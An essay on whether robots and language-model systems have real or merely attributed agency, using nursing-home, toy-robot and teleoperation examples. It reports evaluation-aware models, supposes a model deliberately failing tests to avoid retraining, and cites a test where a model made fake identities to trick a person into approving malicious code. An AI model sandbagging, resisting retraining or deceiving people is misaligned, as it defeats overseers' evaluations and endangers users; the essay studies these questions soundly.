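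Actions can follow patterns from human writing too. The useless key may have attracted GPT-OSS-20B because keys in stories and games are usually worth picking up. An experimenter can reduce this problem by inventing a situation for which texts offer no familiar response, such as secretly swapping the commands that turn Pepper left and right. If Pepper is steering towards a resident, it should detect from its photographs that it is getting further away and start giving the opposite commands. If it keeps saying that it is on its way while moving away from the resident, its words are little evidence of agency.

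### Models that can tell they are in a test

Some models also show signs of recognising a test. Researchers found such signs in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with goals of its own might behave well in an evaluation, or deliberately fail one, to serve those goals. The results would then be a poor guide to its behaviour outside the evaluation.

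Psychologists have a similar problem with people, who may behave differently when they know someone is watching. Psychologists can often hide the purpose of an experiment from participants, but this may be harder with a language model, because its training texts can include descriptions of the experiments researchers use.

Recognising a test could itself be evidence of agency, depending on how the model responds. Suppose a model starts to get easy questions wrong when researchers tell it that they will retrain it if it scores highly, and stops making these mistakes when they tell it that they will retrain it if it scores badly. This would suggest that the model is acting to avoid being retrained, especially if the pattern held when the researchers described the consequences in unfamiliar words. But a model could also behave differently in tests without aiming at any particular result. For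 example, it might write more carefully because the exam answers in its training texts are careful.

Records of a robot's ordinary work avoid part of this problem. Studerus and colleagues' program displays each function the model calls, and engineers could save these calls with their results. Suppose the records from a nursing home show that a cleaner's trolley blocked the corridor on eleven afternoons, and that Pepper reached the resident by another route on nine of them. Nobody set up those afternoons as a test, so the model had less reason to treat them as one. But the engineers would also have had less control over other conditions, and on some of those days a caregiver may have told Pepper which way to go.

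## Does the difference matter if nobody can tell?

A resident who gets her glass of water may not care whether Pepper found its own way round the trolley or a caregiver directed it. Aronsson and Holm end their paper with a scene from the television series *Westworld* in which someone asks a woman whether she is a robot or a human, and she answers, "If you can't tell the difference, does it matter?" They predict that robots will become so good at dealing with people that the distinction between attributed and inherent agency will lose its meaning.

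She could mean that there is no difference, that there is one but nobody can know about it, or that the difference has no practical consequences. These claims need separate arguments. If a coin rolls under a heavy cupboard, it shows heads or tails even if nobody can see it, and the result matters to anyone who has bet on it. Her reply also concerns only the person asking. Someone who has just met her may be unable to tell, but an engineer who built her could.

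Aronsson and Holm point out that human care involves pretence too. A tired caregiver may act more cheerful than he feels, and residents usually go along with it. They suggest that people might come to accept a robot's warmth in the same way, though they allow that people might always suspect it. But the caregiver pretends only about his mood. He can still notice that a resident hasn't eaten and decide to act on it, so his pretence gives no reason to doubt that he is an agent.

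### Agency in the exchange

Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, propose that emotions are a way for agents to coordinate with one another. One person's frown changes what another feels and is ready to do, and the other's response changes the first person's feelings. Damiano and Dumouchel reject the idea, which they trace to Descartes, that an emotion is a private event that a person then shows or fakes.

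The affective loop, which Aronsson and Holm borrow from them, extends this to robots. A robot's smile helps to produce an emotion in the person rather than expressing one the robot already had. Some robots only display emotions, while others also adjust their displays to the person's emotions. Aronsson and Holm argue that in neither case does the person need a false belief about what is going on inside the robot.

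Damiano and Dumouchel explain everyday talk about machines similarly. Suppose a friend lends you his jigsaw and warns you that it is a bit temperamental. He is advising you to handle it gently and leaving you to work out how. He doesn't believe that the saw has moods. When a driver says that her car broke down on purpose, in their view she is recognising that she now has to deal with the car instead of simply using it.

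This is a good account of the jigsaw, but it does not remove the distinction between attributed and inherent agency. Damiano and Dumouchel say that people who talk this way recognise something that to some extent determines its own behaviour, but those people could be wrong. If a hidden operator is choosing a robot's expressions, the loop may still work perfectly, but the person facing the robot is right that an agent is involved and wrong about which one.

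Conversation analysts, who study how people build an exchange one turn at a time, have examined such loops in detail. In *When a Robot Comes to Life*, Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik (2022) analysed 60 seconds of video of a family in Sweden with Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot with animated eyes and forklift arms. They consider a robot an agent when people treat what it does as a meaningful contribution to the interaction, and they make no claim about its inner states.

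In that minute, Cozmo's status changed several times. It rolled towards a man called Niklas and said his name. He looked at it and said hello. Pelikan and colleagues call this "autonomous" agency, and it lasted only as long as the greeting. Then Oskar, a young teenager, used a phone app to make the robot learn his sister Selma's name. It said "Se-ma", and Oskar laughed and said it sounded like *senap*, the Swedish word for mustard. Pelikan and colleagues call this hybrid agency, because Oskar started the prank but could not fully control how Cozmo performed it.

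Selma next held out her fist for Cozmo to bump. When it did nothing, Oskar said it didn't want to, and so ascribed a will to it. Niklas later held a finger in front of its eyes to see whether it would react, treating it as a potential agent. Finally, Selma pointed out its little camera, treating the robot as an object to inspect.

One minute with one family shows how quickly people can make these shifts, but not how common they are or whether Cozmo refused the fist bump. Pelikan and colleagues acknowledge that Oskar may not have believed what he said. Selma kept changing how she moved her fist, as if she might persuade the robot, though her brother might have been able to start the activity from his phone. If Cozmo was waiting for a command from the app, coaxing would not have worked, however the family talked about the robot.

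### An agent from the user's point of view

In *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, Jackson and Williams (2021) make agency depend on what an observer knows. They adopt Floridi and Sanders's three conditions (interactivity, autonomy and adaptability) and add that a *social* agent must be able to affect someone's "face". In politeness theory, face means a person's public self-image and their freedom from being imposed on. A robot that compliments someone's choice of snack affirms their face, while one that asks them to move out of the way threatens it.

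They borrow a formula for how serious a threat to face is:

W = D + P + R

Here D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much the act imposes. With invented scores, a robot's request that a stranger step aside might have D = 3, P = 1 and R = 1, for a total of 5. If the robot asks someone it meets every day, D might fall to 1 and the total to 3. Jackson and Williams do not think anyone can measure these quantities precisely.

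Their main example is SnackBot, a robot that delivered snacks to people over several months. It drove itself, but a person chose its destinations, moved its head and mouth, and selected its remarks from a list. At the user's level of abstraction, which includes only what a customer can observe, SnackBot is a social agent. At the architecture level, where an observer knows which parts control the robot, SnackBot is not an agent by itself because a person controls much of what it does. At the developer's level, which includes the algorithms, it is not an agent either, though the robot and its operator together might be.

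Jackson and Williams propose that "perceived" agency should mean agency at the user's level, and "actual" agency should mean agency at the developer's. This would help researchers say which one they are studying, but it has odd results. A teleoperated robot may qualify as an agent more easily at the user's level than a simple autonomous robot, because the operator makes it look adaptable. At the developer's level, even robots with deep neural networks generally fail, because fixed code governs how they learn. A Pepper that takes its commands from a language model on a distant server would also fail at the architecture level, since Jackson and Williams exclude robots that another machine controls remotely.

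They leave goals and intentions out of their definition because a typical user cannot observe them. That is reasonable for a theory of what users perceive, but less helpful to someone who wants to know what is controlling the robot, because SnackBot's operator chose its remarks whether or not the customers knew.

### Standing without inner properties

Some philosophers set inner properties aside when they ask how people should treat robots. In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) criticises what he calls the standard approach, which bases moral standing on an entity's properties. He looks instead at moral relations and what makes it possible to ascribe standing. *Towards a social-relational approach* relies on how people experience a robot's features within a particular relationship, rather than on knowing with certainty what those features really are. Gunkel, in *Robot rights*,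 also objects to using an intrinsic property to decide who deserves consideration and what is a mere thing.

These views concern moral standing, so they could be correct without settling whether a robot is an agent. Eriko's attachment to Pepper might give the staff a reason not to throw it away in front of her, but it would not show that Pepper had been trying to keep her company.

Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, relies on behaviour instead of relationships. His argument for "ethical behaviourism" is short:

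1. If a robot behaves in roughly the same way as a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, it is right to give the robot the same status.
2. Robots can behave in roughly the same way as such beings.
3. It can therefore be right to give robots significant moral status.

Danaher argues that behaviour is the only evidence anyone has of inner states. He does not deny that these states exist, or even that they ultimately give a being its moral status. If a man discovers that his wife of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based body, but she is as loving as ever, Danaher thinks it would be cruel to decide that she no longer has moral status. He also accepts that behaviour can be faked. If a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, and you see him running up and down the street the next day, you have reason to think he was pretending.

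By this reasoning, a difference in agency would be hard to detect but would still exist. Danaher also counts brain activity as behaviour, because scientists can observe it. The signals inside a robot should then count as behaviour too, and they could reveal a script or a hidden operator that a conversation would not. His view therefore supports the *Westworld* reply less than it first seems to, because an observer who can't tell the difference may only need to look further.

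*Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* examines the behaviourist and relational views together as forms of minimalism. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) argues that the behaviourist view is strongest when it relies on inference to the best explanation. That inference depends on what else could explain the behaviour. In reply to a similar objection, Danaher argues that evolution and breeding also design living things, and that a designed child would still have full moral status. This is a good reason not to deny a robot moral status because it was designed, though a recorded cry of pain is still poor evidence of pain.

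### Prediction, blame and reliance

A robot's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation may depend on what kind of agent it is, if it is one at all. Strasser and Wilby (2023), in *The AI-Stance*, argue that the intentional stance works on a machine only within the domain it was designed for. They think machines can be very good at choosing means to a goal but cannot evaluate or reconsider the goal. Their "AI-stance" treats a machine as fully rational about means but not at all about ends.

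Suppose a caregiver encourages a resident to finish her lunch on some days, and Pepper does so on others. If she started to choke, the caregiver would stop encouraging her, because he wanted her to eat for the sake of her health. On Strasser and Wilby's view, Pepper would continue unless its goal or instructions covered choking.

Robots with language models handle many more situations than their programmers foresaw, so it is now harder to say where a machine's domain ends. Knowing a machine's assigned goal may also not be enough to predict what it will do. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) cites a cyber-security test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued its goal by creating several fake identities and trying to trick a person into approving malicious code. Someone who knew such a model only from friendly conversation would hardly have expected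 this.

Perceived agency can also change whom people blame when something goes wrong. In *When robots appear to have a mind*, Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) showed 63 people seven videos of small humanoid NAO robots failing at tasks. Thirty-one viewers saw robots that seemed to lack ability. In one video, for example, a robot dropped a toy giraffe before it could put it in a box. The other 32 saw robots that seemed to lack effort. In their version of the giraffe video, the robot picked up the toy properly but threw it away.

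Viewers rated the robots from 1 to 5, and the two groups' average scores were:

| Rating | Seemed to lack ability | Seemed to lack effort |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.12 | 2.80 |
| Blame | 1.55 | 2.04 |
| Disappointment | 1.18 | 1.53 |

All three differences were statistically significant. People who attributed more agency to the robots also tended to blame them more, and the difference in blame between the groups disappeared once the researchers accounted for perceived agency. But viewers placed little blame even on the robots that seemed not to try, and they were not significantly angrier with them or less willing to help them.

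The appearance of effort may not have caused these differences. A robot that throws a giraffe away is also more surprising than one that drops it. When van der Woerdt and Haselager took predictability into account, the difference in agency shrank and the difference in blame disappeared. They measured everything at the same time, so they could not establish what caused what.

The researchers had designed both kinds of failure, so the extra blame, whatever its cause, was not evidence that one robot had really tried less hard. Van der Woerdt and Haselager worry that owners and developers may distance themselves from harm if people blame the robot, though they did not test this. Cozmo's sound designer told Pelikan and colleagues that its makers had deliberately built mistakes into its character so that real mistakes would blend in. This is charming in a toy, but in a care robot it could make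 a manufacturer's error look like the robot's decision.

Lonely or frail users have more to lose from mistakenly attributing agency to a robot. As Damiano and Dumouchel explain, the sociologist Sherry Turkle calls social robots a "cheating" technology because they lead people, especially vulnerable people, to expect affection that the robots cannot return. Damiano and Dumouchel reply that this criticism condemns every social robot, including those that help autistic children develop social skills. They would rather designers ask whether a particular robot strengthens people's ties with one another or helps them avoid human company.

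Their reply is persuasive against a ban on all social robots, but it does not resolve the worry about deception. They concede that treating a machine as an agent often leads people to form beliefs about its mind, and that these beliefs may be false. Turkle's complaint is mainly about feelings, but false beliefs about agency can be dangerous too. Suppose Pepper tells a resident every night that it is looking after her, and she stops wearing her alarm pendant. If Pepper is only playing a recording and does not monitor her, nobody will come when she falls. Her safety depends on what the robot detects and does, whether or not it feels anything for her.

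Aronsson and Holm worry that people who get used to treating machines as almost human may start to treat human beings as almost machines. This worry is hard to reconcile with their prediction, because treating people that way would be a mistake only if there were still an important difference between humans and machines.

### A robot with a hidden operator

The user of a teleoperated robot may be unable to tell who is acting, but somebody else knows. Suppose a resident of a nursing home asks Pepper whether she has taken her evening tablets. It wrongly says yes, and she misses a dose and becomes ill. The answer might have come from an operator in another room who didn't check, a fixed script that says yes to this question after six o'clock, or a language model. The resident hears the same word in the same voice in each case, and she may be no better at telling the cases apart than the people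 who sat beside iCub were.

The claim that there is no difference fails here. The operator could have looked at the medication chart but did not bother, while the script had no way to look at anything. Even a follower of Dennett can accept this, because the systems would behave differently in other circumstances. For instance, the first Pepper would stop answering if the operator went home. The example does not show whether the language model is an agent or settle the dispute over two robots that would behave alike in every possible situation.

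The claim that nobody can know also fails, because the operator knows who chose the answer and a manager could find out from the robot's records. It may still be true that nobody can know whether a robot has felt experience or relates to its past as its own, but that is a much narrower claim than the one Aronsson and Holm make about agency in general.

The claim that the difference has no practical consequences is harder to dismiss. A court could order the nursing home to compensate the resident in all three cases without asking what was going on inside the robot. Fourie separates legal agency from moral agency and points out that corporations can already make contracts and appear in court in their own name. A legal system could therefore decide who pays for harm robots do before philosophers agree on whether robots have agency.

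But compensation is only part of responsibility. The operator may deserve blame for carelessness, and so may an employer who gave her forty robots to run at once. With the script, the blame might belong to whoever wrote it or to the home that installed it without testing it. The language model is the hardest case. Fourie notes that nobody named a particular person or company as responsible after recent incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Even if the model was an agent, it would not necessarily be responsible. The home also has to prevent the next mistake, and retraining the operator would not fix a script.

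For some purposes, the difference does not matter. A SnackBot customer who only wants a biscuit can thank the robot without knowing who chose its words, and a researcher can study how people return a robot's greeting without knowing what produced the greeting. But the resident may have told Pepper about her illness or a quarrel with her son because she thought only a machine was listening. If an operator was in the next room, a stranger heard all of it, and she could not have found this out by talking to the robot.
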